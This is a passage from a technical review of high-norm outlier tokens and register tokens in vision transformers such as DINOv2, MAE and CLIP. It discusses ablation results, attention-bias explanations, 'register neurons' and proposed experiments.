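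The same calculation for outliers within one image gives a deviation of about 2.2 degrees and a length of about 17. Outliers thus differ more between images than within an image, as expected if the outliers in an image share some global content. The probe results show that at least some of this content identifies the class, although the angles alone would also be consistent with something as simple as overall brightness.

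The large component that outliers share might still make a probe harder to train, because gradient descent adjusts weights slowly along small variations when a constant component is much larger. This could explain why probes on outliers reach only 68% or 69% accuracy on ImageNet in ViT-g but 84.5% in ViT-L, where the last block removes most of the outliers' extra length. An easy test would be to subtract the average outlier from every ViT-g outlier before training the probe.

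Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied register tokens and also concluded that the findings of Darcet and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are "not at all at odds". In the ViT-g trained with registers, they took the register with the highest norm at the second-to-last layer and compared it between images. The average cosine similarity was 0.9989, an angle of about 2.7 degrees. A few very large coordinates produce this similarity, but the keys and values are linear functions of the token and can depend on the other coordinates instead. Lappe and Giese also plotted the register after LayerNorm and found the largest coordinates much reduced.

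LayerNorm divides all coordinates by the same standard deviation, which on its own would leave the varying part of an outlier at only about 7% of the vector. A learned scale that shrinks the largest coordinates makes the others a larger share of the input to attention. The network could therefore read image information from these tokens, but this doesn't establish that it does.

### Outlier tokens as an attention bias

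Sun and colleagues start from the massive activations that make such tokens so long. After LayerNorm, a token with massive activations looks almost the same in every image, so its key and value are nearly constant too. Call them k′ and v′. Attention then behaves as if it had one extra, fixed entry:

Attention(Q, K, V; k′, v′) = softmax(Q[Kᵀ k′]/√d) [V; v′ᵀ]

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the ordinary tokens, d is the length of a key, and the brackets mean that k′ and v′ are appended to K and V. A token with query q receives

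Σ pᵢvᵢ + p′v′, where p′ = exp(q·k′/√d) / (exp(q·k′/√d) + Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)).

The vector v′ never changes, but its weight p′ depends on the query. If q matches k′ closely, p′ is near 1 and the token receives v′ and almost nothing from the image. An attention head can use this to avoid mixing in other patches when they contain nothing useful for the token.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea by training small GPT-2 language models. When they made the key k′ and value v′ explicit parameters of every attention head, the massive activations disappeared and the model predicted text equally well. Massive activations still appeared when they fixed both vectors at zero, and when they added a learned v′ directly to the output without a matching key.

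The vision experiment changed the two largest activations in CLIP ViT-L at layer 13, where they first appear. Setting them to zero significantly reduced zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, while setting them to their average values had a negligible effect. The network's accuracy therefore depends on the large values being present, but not on how they vary between images.

This experiment is compatible with global storage, because it changes two coordinates and leaves the rest of the token alone. Whatever a probe can read may lie in the other coordinates. A second test by Sun and colleagues is much more demanding. They took DINOv2 models trained with four registers and replaced every register, at the output of every layer, with its average over 10,000 ImageNet images. The registers could then carry nothing specific to the image. ImageNet accuracy hardly moved:

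| DINOv2 model with registers | Accuracy with normal registers | Accuracy with registers fixed at their means |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| Base | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Large | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| Giant | 87.0 | 87.0 |

In ViT-g, Sun and colleagues found massive activations only in the third register, which also received most of the [CLS] attention in the last layer. That register has evidently taken over the role of the outlier patches. Any image-specific content a probe might find in it made no difference to classification.

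Jiang and colleagues combined the four registers of a trained ViT-L into one synthetic token by taking the most extreme of the four values in each coordinate. In the last layer, this token's contribution to the attention output had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with that of all four registers. This suggests that registers in that layer mainly hold large activations, but the similarity is low enough that they may also do something else.

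These biases aren't crucial in every network. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the intervention on a wide range of language models. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 5.13 to 8,977 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B. Replacing them with their means was almost always harmless. They found no clear sign of which models depend on massive activations, so the result for CLIP ViT-L may not extend to every vision transformer with outliers.

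### Information that can be read and information the network uses

A register or outlier token may contain information about the image's class simply because it attended to other tokens that contain it. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to replace the token's content and see how the output changes. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) shows that the result depends heavily on the replacement they choose.

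They worked with DINOv2 trained with registers and with DINOv3, a later family that also has four registers. After every block, they replaced the registers with one of four things: zeros, the average registers for that layer, random noise with the same mean and variance, or registers taken from other images. For the Small models, the scores were:

| Registers replaced with | DINOv2 classification | DINOv2 segmentation | DINOv3 classification | DINOv3 segmentation |
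|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Average registers | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Matched noise | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Registers from other images | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

Registers from a different image work as well as the original ones, so the harm from replacing registers with zeros does not prove that they are indispensable. Zero vectors are unlike anything the later layers received in training, and the disturbance grows from layer to layer. Replacing [CLS] with its average, however, cut classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. This shows that the method can detect image-specific content when the network depends on it. The Base models showed the same pattern.

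Parodi and colleagues extended the result of Sun and colleagues from classification to segmentation and to matching points between images. Like Jiang and colleagues, they could also read class information from individual registers, so the same tokens contain information that these tasks don't need.

However, their results come from Small and Base models, where DINOv2 has no outliers even without registers, so the registers may never have taken over an outlier's role. The only such test on ViT-g is the classification test by Sun and colleagues. Testing segmentation in ViT-g with averaged or swapped registers would reveal much more about outliers.

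If attention needs a constant entry, [CLS] is a natural source for it in small models without outliers or registers. Parodi and colleagues found that zeroing [CLS] lowered segmentation by 37.1 points in DINOv2-S without registers, but by only 0.7 points with them. Perhaps [CLS] supplies this entry in the first model and the registers supply it in the second. But the comparison relies on zeroing, which their own results show to be misleading. Repeating it with an average [CLS] and measuring segmentation would show whether the patches need the image information in [CLS] or just a typical vector in that position.

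Sun and colleagues fixed all the registers in ViT-g at their means and lost no accuracy, but Lappe and Giese report a result that seems to contradict this. They split the attention output that [CLS] receives in the last layer into a part from the patches and a part from the registers, then measured how well each part alone preserved the similarities between images found in the full output. The patch part preserved them almost perfectly in the Small and Base models, but the register part did better than the patch part in ViT-g. They concluded that information from registers dominates the global representation in large models.

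Both results can be true. The register part of the output is a sum of terms p′v′. Even if every v′ is constant, p′ changes with the [CLS] query, which depends on the image. ViT-g has 24 heads and four registers, so [CLS] could receive up to 96 different weights on constant vectors. The similarities between images would then appear in the register part even though the registers supplied no information about any image. Lappe and Giese found that the share of attention going to registers varies a lot between images in ViT-g. The last layer may also matter little in ViT-g, since they found that [CLS] was already close to its final value one layer earlier in the version without registers. Repeating their analysis with the registers fixed at their means would distinguish between these explanations.

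Other results suggest that the readable content is largely redundant. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained classifiers on [CLS] and the average patch token, then added all four registers. This changed accuracy from 82.28% to 82.12% for DINOv2-S, from 85.07% to 84.92% for Base, and from 86.62% to 86.74% for Large. The class information in the registers apparently already exists in [CLS] and the patch tokens.

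In a related study of CLIP's outlier patches, Ro and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each token as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large dictionary. They shifted each image by one patch, measured how far each feature's activity moved relative to the picture, and called the features that moved a lot "global". In CLIP ViT-B/16, these features are about 50 times as active on outlier tokens as on other tokens. Removing the global features raised an ImageNet probe's accuracy from 74.8% to 75.5%, with similar small gains in two larger CLIP models.

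The label "global" may overstate what these features encode. Outlier tokens jump to different patches when the image shifts, so any feature that is active on them jumps too. A feature that only marked a token as an outlier would therefore score as highly global. The removal result is more useful. A classifier does slightly better without most of what makes these tokens unusual, though Ro and colleagues suggest that removal may simply make the remaining information easier for a linear classifier to use.

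All of these tests use standard tasks on frozen features, and other applications may depend more on the information in a register. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026), for instance, uses a register-like token from a frozen vision model as a source of global information for generating images. A token's content can be useful there even if the original network doesn't use it.

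### Are outlier tokens "texture sinks"?

Varma and colleagues, in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, propose instead that outlier tokens hold information about texture and background, and registers hold higher-level concepts. They trained one sparse autoencoder on registers and another on high-norm patches, both at layer 8. For each feature, they collected the nine patches that activated it most and had a vision-language model describe them. The descriptions of outlier features were mostly about backgrounds and textures.

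The descriptions are weak evidence about what the tokens contain, because they are based on the pixels of the patch where a token sits. If an outlier sits on grass, the description will mention grass, even if the token no longer encodes the grass and instead encodes the type of airplane in the picture. The probes of Darcet and colleagues suggest that true outliers behave roughly this way.

The choice of DINOv2-S is a problem here too. If that model's high-norm patches are just ordinary patches, it is unsurprising that they describe their own texture.

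Their main quantitative evidence is a comparison of ablations. Removing the five most active register features lowered the similarity of the model's representations to the originals by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for outlier features, and they conclude that register features are about 150 times as important. But the two figures come from different networks, one trained with registers and one without. In a control that removed features using an autoencoder trained on all tokens, similarity fell by 7.86% in the network with registers and 0.65% in the one without, so the network with registers is much more sensitive to this kind of change. The effect of removing register features is about six times that of the control in the same network.

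Removing the five *least* active register features did almost as much damage (47.05%), so the damage has little to do with what the removed features represent. Part of it may come from the autoencoder, which changes the registers substantially even before any features are removed. Its reconstructions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals. Reconstructing the registers without removing any features would show how much of the 48% is due to poor reconstruction.

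Varma and colleagues recognize that the identity of the features can't explain the drop, and suggest instead that registers absorb a computational load. To support this, they replaced registers with their means one after another. The first replacement lowered similarity by about 0.01, but after the second the total drop was about 0.50.

This conflicts with the results of Parodi and colleagues, who replaced all four registers in the same DINOv2-S model with their means at every layer. The patch tokens kept a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the originals, and accuracy barely changed. Sun and colleagues got a consistent result from their register-mean test on that model size. A drop of 0.50 looks more like the effect of replacing the registers with zeros, which lowered patch similarity to 0.605. The averages Varma and colleagues inserted may have been unlike real registers, for example because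 they came from the wrong layer or from several registers pooled.

The most direct test of what outlier tokens do would be to swap one image's outlier tokens for another's in the standard ViT-g, layer by layer, leaving every other token unchanged. If classification and segmentation stayed the same, the outliers' image-specific content would be a by-product that the network doesn't use. If they got worse, the network would be reading that content back, as Darcet and colleagues proposed.

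## Original DINO and masked autoencoders: models without outlier tokens

The original DINO has no outlier tokens, and the masked autoencoder MAE has none of the massive activations that usually accompany them. Comparing the released models doesn't reveal what DINOv2 added to DINO that produces outliers, because DINO exists only in sizes at which DINOv2 also has none. MAE can't isolate the cause either, because its entire training method differs from both.

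### How clean is DINO?

Darcet and colleagues compared the output norms of DINO ViT-B/16 with those of DINOv2 ViT-g/14. DINO's norms stayed below the range where DINOv2's outliers begin, but this is weak evidence that DINO has no outliers, because ViT-g tokens have twice as many coordinates. If the coordinates have the same typical size, norms in ViT-g are √2 times as large, so 150 in ViT-g corresponds to about 106 in a Base model. The plots provide better evidence because they show no separate group of high-norm tokens in DINO.

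Baxevanakis and colleagues reached the same conclusion from norm maps of the Small DINO model. They ran none of their probes on DINO, so visual inspection of the maps is their only evidence. Together, the two studies cover both model sizes that Caron and colleagues trained.

An output without outliers doesn't rule out outliers inside the network, since the last block of the public DINOv2-L removes most of their extra norm. Two observations make hidden outliers unlikely in DINO. Its last-layer attention maps, which depend on the tokens entering the final block, have no bright spots on the background. The object discovery method LOST uses keys from the same layer and works well with both sizes of DINO. The corloc of 61.9 that Darcet and colleagues quote comes from the Small model, not the Base model whose norms they plotted. Outliers could still form and disappear in earlier blocks, and norm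 histograms for every layer would show whether they do.

DINO's patch tokens also keep a good description of their own patches. Caron and colleagues tested this on the video benchmark DAVIS 2017 by tracking an object's outline from frame to frame, matching patches to their nearest neighbors in other frames. They trained nothing on top of the features. DINO ViT-S/8 scored 69.9 on a measure that combines region overlap and contour accuracy, while a label-trained model of the same size scored 66.0. An image-level loss alone therefore doesn't force a network to overwrite patch content, at least at this size. DINO's features do have other faults. Shi and colleagues found that the patch most similar to [CLS] is often background.

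### What changed between DINO and DINOv2

Oquab and colleagues changed much more than the masked-patch loss. These are the main differences between DINO and the largest DINOv2 model:

| | DINO | DINOv2 ViT-g |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on [CLS] | Match the teacher | Match the teacher, plus a term that spreads images apart (KoLeo) |
| Loss on patches | None | Match the teacher on hidden patches |
| Training images | ImageNet-1k, 1.3 million | LVD-142M, 142 million |
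| Largest model | 12 layers, 85 million parameters | 40 layers, 1.1 billion parameters |
| Training length | About 375,000 steps of 1,024 images in the 300-epoch runs | 625,000 steps of 3,072 images |
| Patch size in pixels | 16 or 8 | 14 |
| Final weight decay | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Final resolution | 224 × 224 | 518 × 518 for an extra 10,000 steps |

DINOv2 also gained a different feed-forward layer (SwiGLU), learned scaling of each layer's output (LayerScale) and a new way of balancing the teacher's outputs. The two models were trained on different data, although Baxevanakis and colleagues list LVD-142M for both.

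Existing results rule out several of these changes as necessary causes of outliers. Darcet and colleagues trained their own DINOv2 ViT-L on ImageNet-22k and found clear outliers, so LVD-142M isn't needed. Shi and colleagues report high-norm tokens in a vision transformer trained with labels on ImageNet-1k, so a small dataset doesn't prevent outliers either. The high-resolution phase isn't needed, because outliers appear in ViT-g after a third of training, long before that phase begins.

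The distilled models help rule out other possible causes of outliers. Oquab and colleagues trained the public Small, Base and Large models with ordinary MLP layers instead of SwiGLU, and without hiding patches from the student or randomly skipping layers. Jiang and colleagues still found outliers in the public ViT-L. This evidence is weaker than a run from scratch, because the student may have picked up the outliers by imitating a teacher that has them. But the Small and Base students imitated the same teacher and formed none.

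The large DINOv2 models are trained with a masked-patch loss and have outliers, while DINO has neither. One might expect the reverse, because the loss rewards patch tokens for describing their own patches. For each hidden patch, it is −Σ p_t log p_s, where p_t and p_s are the teacher's and the student's output distributions.

The masked-patch loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for outliers to form. OpenCLIP and DeiT-III lack it and form outliers, while DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B were trained with a patch-level loss and formed none. The masked-patch loss might still contribute in large models, perhaps by penalizing the spread of global information over all patches, so that training concentrates it in a few. Oquab and colleagues trained a model without this loss that scored 44.2 on ADE20k segmentation, compared with 47.1 with the loss, but they published no norms for either version.

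A 300-epoch DINO run lasts longer than DINOv2 ViT-g had trained when its outliers appeared if training is measured in steps, but not if it is measured in images. The DINO run takes about 375,000 steps, and outliers appeared in ViT-g at roughly 208,000. But DINO's batches are a third as large, so the run processes about 384 million images, compared with about 640 million for ViT-g by that step. DINO would need about 500 epochs to process as many. The headline Small model probably trained for longer than 300 epochs, since its ImageNet accuracy is 77.0%, compared with 76.1% for the 300-epoch version.

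More training might not have produced outliers at DINO's model sizes. The distilled DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B trained for 625,000 steps of 2,048 images each, or 1.28 billion in total, and still had no outliers.

DINOv2 ViT-g/14 has about thirteen times as many parameters as DINO ViT-B/16, and the two models also differ in everything else in the table. At equal size, the contrast disappears, because neither Base model has outlier tokens. DINOv2 has them only from Large upward, and Caron and colleagues left training a Large DINO model for future work.

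Darcet and colleagues call DINO an exception among modern vision transformers because it has no outlier tokens. However, everything known about DINO and DINOv2 is consistent with the simple explanation that DINO was too small to develop them. DINO would be an exception within the DINO line only if someone trained a larger version and found no outliers.

### The objective matters at Base size

Size can't be the whole explanation, because Base models in other families do have outliers. The families compare as follows:

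| Family | Base | Large | Larger sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | None | No model | No model |
| DINOv2 | None | Outliers | Outliers |
| MAE | No massive activations | No massive activations | Unclear |
| OpenCLIP | Outliers | Outliers | Outliers |
| DeiT-III | Outliers | Outliers | Outliers |

At Base size, the models trained with labels or captions have outliers and the models trained on images alone don't. Base models all have 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, so this comparison is much better evidence that the training method affects outliers than the contrast between DINO and DINOv2 is.

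The two most closely matched models are DINO ViT-B/16 and the label-trained ViT-B/16 of Shi and colleagues. They share an architecture, a patch size and a dataset, but only the label-trained model has high-norm tokens. Their training recipes also differ in details such as image augmentation and weight decay, so the labels may not be the cause of the high-norm tokens.

DINO has no loss on patch tokens, so such a loss can't explain why the self-supervised Base models lack outliers. DINO and DINOv2 do both use small crops. A 96-pixel crop contains only 36 patches of 16 pixels and covers less than half of the original image. Training the network to match the teacher from so few patches may keep it from discarding the information in any of them. This is only a guess, and it can't explain why the larger DINOv2 models, which also use small crops, form outliers.

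Training a Base DINO without small crops and plotting its token norms would show whether small crops affect outlier tokens. This test would take little compute. Caron and colleagues trained a Small DINO without small crops, and a 300-epoch run of this kind took them about 46 hours on 16 GPUs. Removing the small crops lowered the model's nearest-neighbor accuracy on ImageNet from 72.8% to 67.9%.

### MAE's uniformly large coordinate

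In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues examined ViT-L models from CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE at the second-to-last layer. CLIP and DINOv2 each had a few massive activations, on a few patch tokens. MAE had none, but its coordinate 927 was large in every token.

They also list MAE ViT-B among the models without massive activations, but do not say whether ViT-H has any. They measured single coordinates, not norms, so a histogram of MAE's norms would be useful.

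Sun and colleagues draw a related distinction in language models between massive activations and outlier features. A massive activation is a single value, at one coordinate of one token, whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. An outlier feature is a coordinate that is large across many tokens. The researchers found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which coincided with the coordinates that hold massive activations. MAE's coordinate 927 looks more like an outlier feature.

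The difference matters because a coordinate that is equally large everywhere can't make one token stand out. It lengthens every token by a similar amount, and it doesn't attract attention to any of them. To see why, write token i after LayerNorm as uᵢ + a·e, where e is the unit vector for coordinate 927, a is its shared value, and uᵢ holds everything else. If W_K is the key matrix, a query q gives token i the score

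q·W_K uᵢ + a(q·W_K e).

The second term is the same for every token. Adding the same number c to all the scores leaves the softmax unchanged, because e^c appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

exp(sᵢ + c) / Σ exp(sⱼ + c) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ).

The shared coordinate does affect the values. With value matrix W_V and attention weights pᵢ that sum to one, the output is

Σ pᵢW_V(uᵢ + a·e) = Σ pᵢW_V uᵢ + a·W_V e.

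Every token therefore receives the same extra vector, a·W_V e, regardless of its query, but with an outlier token, each token's query determines how much of the constant vector it receives.

Coordinate 927 is therefore unlikely to be MAE's substitute for an attention bias. Sun and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments support this, because a learned constant without its own key didn't stop massive activations from forming. The argument is exact only if the coordinate has the same value in all tokens after LayerNorm, since small differences between tokens could still affect attention slightly.

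### Does an image-level target cause outliers?

MAE's loss has no term for the image as a whole. If outlier tokens collect global information, as Darcet and colleagues propose, MAE's training should encourage them less. Plain patches also remain useful in MAE, since the color of visible sky helps the model reconstruct hidden sky nearby.

MAE's features seem to be less organized around the content of the whole image. Oquab and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by finding the most similar images in the training set. Frozen features from MAE ViT-H reached 49.4% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for the much smaller DINO ViT-S/8. With a trained linear classifier, MAE reached 76.6% and DINO 79.2%, so MAE's features contain class information, but it has less influence on how similar two images' features are.

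However, an image-level target isn't sufficient to produce outliers, because DINO trains only on such a target and has no outliers at Base size. Language models suggest that it isn't necessary either. GPT-2 and LLaMA2 both develop massive activations, although they learn to predict the next word at each position and have no target for the text as a whole. The lack of a global target may help explain why MAE has no outliers, but it doesn't generally prevent massive activations in transformers.

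MAE may also have an advantage unrelated to its loss. Sun and colleagues point out that its pretraining adds a dummy token to the patches. Some fine-tuned versions classify images from the average patch token and ignore the dummy token, which makes it equivalent to a register. When they replaced this token with its average at every layer, accuracy stayed at 82.6% for Base, 85.5% for Large and 86.7% for Huge. The classifier evidently doesn't need any image-specific information from the token.

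MAE may therefore have clean patches partly because its dummy token serves as a register. If that token worked like the register that absorbs the outliers in DINOv2 ViT-g, it would probably have massive activations too, but Sun and colleagues found none in MAE ViT-L. It could still provide a useful constant without extreme values. Pretraining MAE without the dummy token would show whether the patches stay clean.

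### Other models and the missing experiment

iBOT, the method from which DINOv2 took its masked-patch loss, is a natural place to look for the cause. Oquab and colleagues started from an iBOT ViT-L on ImageNet-22k and added DINOv2's other components in sequence, including LayerScale, KoLeo, SwiGLU, smaller patches and larger batches. Nearest-neighbor accuracy rose from 74.5% to 82.0% along the way. The last model in this series is close to the ViT-L in which Darcet and colleagues found outliers.

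Norm histograms for the whole series would show where outliers first appear. If the starting model already has them, none of the later additions is necessary to produce them. Oquab and colleagues also trained ViT-g on four different datasets for equal numbers of steps, and comparing norms across those runs would isolate the effect of data. They report accuracy for these models, not norms. The dataset runs were also shorter than the final one, so if they showed no outliers, training might have stopped too early for outliers to appear.

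Testing other released models could narrow the possible explanations without any new training. Mugs and MSN are self-supervised methods with Large models trained on ImageNet-1k, so they combine DINO's dataset with a size at which DINOv2 has outliers. I-JEPA predicts the features of hidden image areas instead of their pixels, and V-JEPA 2 does something similar for video. Outliers in either would suggest that MAE has none because it predicts pixels, not because it lacks an image-level target.

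These models still differ from each other in several ways at once. Shi and colleagues varied patch size and the range of attention one at a time, but they used models trained with labels and measured the location of the patch most similar to [CLS] rather than token norms.

It would take six training runs to separate the effect of the training objective from that of model size. Starting from the DINOv2 setup that Darcet and colleagues used on ImageNet-22k, researchers would train a Base and a Large model with each of three losses: the [CLS] loss alone, the masked-patch loss alone, and both together. All six runs would use the same images, crops, batch size and number of steps, with no registers and no distillation. The researchers would record the norms at every layer throughout training, because outliers can appear late and can be missing from the last block's output.

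The Large model with both losses should reproduce the known outliers. The other two Large models would then distinguish between the main explanations:

| Large model, [CLS] loss alone | Large model, masked-patch loss alone | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | None | The image-level loss produces outliers once the model is large enough, and DINO was too small |
| None | Outliers | The patch loss produces them, and MAE is clean for some other reason |
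| Outliers | Outliers | Scale matters more than the choice between these losses |
| None | None | Outliers need both losses together |

The Large model with only the [CLS] loss is the most informative of the six, because it is essentially the larger DINO that Caron and colleagues never trained. Training it only requires setting the weight of the masked-patch loss to zero in the existing setup. Finding no outliers would be convincing only if the run processed well over 640 million images, by which point ViT-g had formed its outliers.

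## CLIP and OpenCLIP: the neurons that create outlier tokens

OpenCLIP forms outlier tokens at every size from Base upward, but their norms don't increase with model size. Baxevanakis and colleagues found much higher output norms in OpenCLIP-B than in OpenCLIP-H, which has about seven times as many parameters. Tokens in OpenCLIP-H have 1,280 coordinates instead of 768, so its norms would be about 1.3 times as large if the coordinates had the same typical size in both models. The higher norms in the smaller model are further evidence that size isn't the only cause of outlier tokens.

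The choice of captioned images doesn't seem to determine whether outliers form either, since OpenAI's CLIP, the public OpenCLIP and Darcet and colleagues' own OpenCLIP were trained on different collections and all have outliers at Base size.

OpenCLIP-B is also small enough to study neuron by neuron. Jiang and colleagues did so and found that editing ten neurons let them control where its outliers form.

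### From a jump in norm to ten neurons

Jiang and colleagues traced the largest patch norm through OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, as they did for DINOv2-L. The norm jumped at the MLP of layer 6 (the seventh of 12), and strong [CLS] attention to single patches appeared right afterward. This order suggests that the MLP creates the outliers and that the strong attention to them follows as a result.

The researchers averaged the activation of every neuron in that MLP over the highest-norm patch token from each of 1,000 images, then did the same for a randomly chosen ordinary patch. On ordinary patches, the activations were spread fairly symmetrically. On the highest-norm patches, most were near zero, but fewer than ten neurons had consistently large activations. The activation maps of three of these neurons matched the map of patch norms almost perfectly, so the neurons fire on every outlier in an image,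 not just the highest-norm one.

Some neurons in earlier layers produce similar maps before any patch token has a high norm. The network therefore seems to determine which tokens will become outliers before layer 6.

Jiang and colleagues call the neurons responsible "register neurons" and find them as follows:

1. In each image i, list the outlier positions Oᵢ, where the token norm exceeds a threshold (75 for this model).
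2. For every neuron n up to a chosen layer, average its activation aₙ over those positions.
3. Average the results over all M images, which gives the score (1/M) Σᵢ (1/|Oᵢ|) Σ_{p∈Oᵢ} aₙ(i, p).
4. Keep the k neurons with the highest scores.

The OpenCLIP search selected ten of the 18,432 neurons in layers 0 to 5. These ten therefore act before the jump in token norm and are distinct from the neurons that fire in layer 6. Changing neurons in layer 5 or earlier also changes the activations in layer 6, so the early neurons apparently mark a patch and the later ones help increase its token's norm.

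The score ignores a neuron's activation on ordinary patches, so a neuron that fires strongly everywhere would also rank highly. Showing that the selected neurons matter requires an intervention.

### Moving an outlier to another patch

To move an outlier, Jiang and colleagues take each register neuron's highest activation in the image, assign it to a target patch, and set the neuron's activation to zero on all other tokens. For example, if a neuron has activations of 0.1, 9, 0.2 and 7 on four patches and the third is the target, the activations become 0, 0, 9 and 0. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

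A randomly chosen target patch ended up with a high norm in the last layer and drew strong [CLS] attention, while the other patches no longer had high norms. The intervention could also produce outliers at several chosen patches at once, including patches arranged in the shape of a heart.

The register neurons therefore help cause outliers rather than merely firing alongside them. Outliers usually form on plain patches, but any patch can become one once the neurons fire on it, so plainness must affect whether the neurons fire, not what happens afterward.

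The researchers tested whether other neurons could also move the outliers. They first picked random neurons, the same number in each layer, and copied each one's own highest activation to the target patch. The outliers didn't move. The random neurons' activations may have been too low, so in a second control the researchers gave them the highest activations of the register neurons. The target's norm stayed low. Strong activation therefore isn't enough, and the vector that the neuron adds to the token must matter too.

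Jiang and colleagues examined these vectors for four register neurons in layer 5. All four had large weights at the same few coordinates, such as 579 and 408, and random neurons did not. Sharing coordinates lets neurons reinforce each other. Ten vectors of length L add up to a length of 10L if they point the same way, but only to about √10 × L, or 3.2L, if their directions are unrelated. The shared coordinates also fit the finding of Sun and colleagues that massive activations occur at a few fixed coordinates.

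### Switching the neurons off

Jiang and colleagues found that setting the register neurons to zero on every token, without moving their activations elsewhere, reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 55.6%, a relative loss of about 20%. In this test, the model classifies an image by comparing its vector with text vectors for the class names.

The network might have lost either information about the image or a constant that its attention layers rely on. To find out which, Jiang and colleagues supplied only the constant. They first moved the outliers into an extra token and averaged that token's key and value over 1,000 images, separately for each attention head. Then they switched off the register neurons and gave each head its averaged key and value as a fixed extra entry. This is the attention bias that Sun and colleagues had proposed, but added without training.

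Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and the outlier tokens disappeared from every layer. Because the added keys and values are the same for every image, OpenCLIP-B evidently doesn't need image-specific content in its outliers for zero-shot classification. This is more direct evidence about outliers than the experiments that averaged register tokens, since this model was trained without registers. The result agrees with Sun and colleagues' test of massive activations in CLIP ViT-L. Jiang and colleagues tested the attention bias only on classification, so segmentation could still depend on what the outliers contain.

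### The same kind of mechanism in DINOv2-L

Jiang and colleagues repeated the search on DINOv2-L and again found a few neurons that fire on all the outliers. Forcing these neurons to fire on a random patch moved the high norm and the [CLS] attention to that patch.

| | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 12 | 24 |
| Layer whose MLP causes the jump | 6 | 17 |
| Strongly active neurons in that layer | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 25 |
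| Layers searched | 0 to 5 | 0 to 17 |
| Neurons edited | 10 | 45 |
| Norm threshold | 75 | 150 |

In both CLIP and OpenCLIP, a small set of MLP neurons determines where outliers form. The models were trained separately, so a neuron's index in one doesn't identify a matching neuron in the other, and each new model needs its own search for these neurons.

The researchers chose how many neurons to edit, so that number doesn't measure how many register neurons exist. For a CLIP ViT-L/14 inside a vision-language model, they edited 100, although that encoder has as many neurons as DINOv2-L. The difference in the layer where the jump occurs is hard to interpret because the models differ in size as well as training. Locating the jump in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, which has the same depth and width as DINOv2-L, would separate the two effects. The random-neuron controls cover only OpenCLIP, so the causal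 evidence for DINOv2-L is slightly weaker.

CLIP also has a version whose image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network. A single attention layer at the end of this encoder combines the features from different parts of the image. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) reports that this layer directs extreme attention to the last token in every image, but that the tokens entering it have no outlier features. Switching off neurons one at a time revealed fewer than 18 that strongly affect this attention.

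Training with captions can therefore produce a few neurons that control attention without producing high-norm tokens. A vision transformer's outliers appear in different places from image to image. The location here may be fixed because this layer adds the same position embeddings to its input for every image.

### What triggers the neurons

Outliers in these models tend to appear in plain areas, as they do in DINOv2 ViT-g. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that outlier patches in OpenCLIP-B resemble their neighbors more than other patches do, and in the example images in *SinkPruner*, outliers also tend to be in locally repetitive regions. But most images have many more plain patches than outliers.

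Ro and colleagues tested how stable the choice is. They took two crops of an image, one shifted diagonally from the other by a single patch. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the crops share a 13 by 13 grid of patches with identical pixels. Only the position embeddings and the patches along the edges differ.

For 1,000 images, they compared how the last layer's [CLS] attention was distributed over the patches shared by the two crops. They measured the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance attention would have to move to turn one map into the other. It was 5.4 patches for attention to outliers and 2.5 patches for attention to other patches. Two random points in a grid of this size are about 6.8 patches apart on average, so a shift of one patch moves the outliers almost as far as choosing new positions at random would. A patch's content may make it a candidate, but small changes in its surroundings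 or position determine which candidates become outliers. Jiang and colleagues don't explain how, but say that attention layers and position embeddings may contribute.

Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, studied the same neurons to improve quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to reduce the memory and computation it needs. A few huge activations make quantization inaccurate, so the team measured the input to the second linear layer of each MLP, which is the list of neuron activations for a token. Extreme values first appeared in the middle of the networks they examined, typically around blocks 5 to 8.

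Their explanation is that the network needs several blocks to recognize which patches carry no useful information. To test this, they painted the backgrounds of images black and gave the images to SigLIP-B/16, an encoder that also learns from captions but whose loss scores each image–text pair separately. As predicted, the extreme activations appeared earlier and were larger. Removing the foreground instead made almost no difference. However, a perfectly black background is easy to recognize as empty but also unlike most photographs, so the earlier activations could be a response to unusual input. Photographs with naturally plain backgrounds would be a fairer test.

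Kim and colleagues also compared the neuron activations of outlier tokens from different images in SigLIP-B/16. The outlier tokens' activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.26 for normal tokens. This means that largely the same neurons fire on outliers in every image, as expected from the work on register neurons, which was done on a different model.

### Hiding written words

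If a patch loses its content when it becomes an outlier, moving outliers onto part of an image should hide that part from the network. Jiang and colleagues tested this with typographic attacks, in which writing on an object misleads CLIP. For example, a photograph of a cup with "dog" written on it may match the caption "dog" better than "cup".

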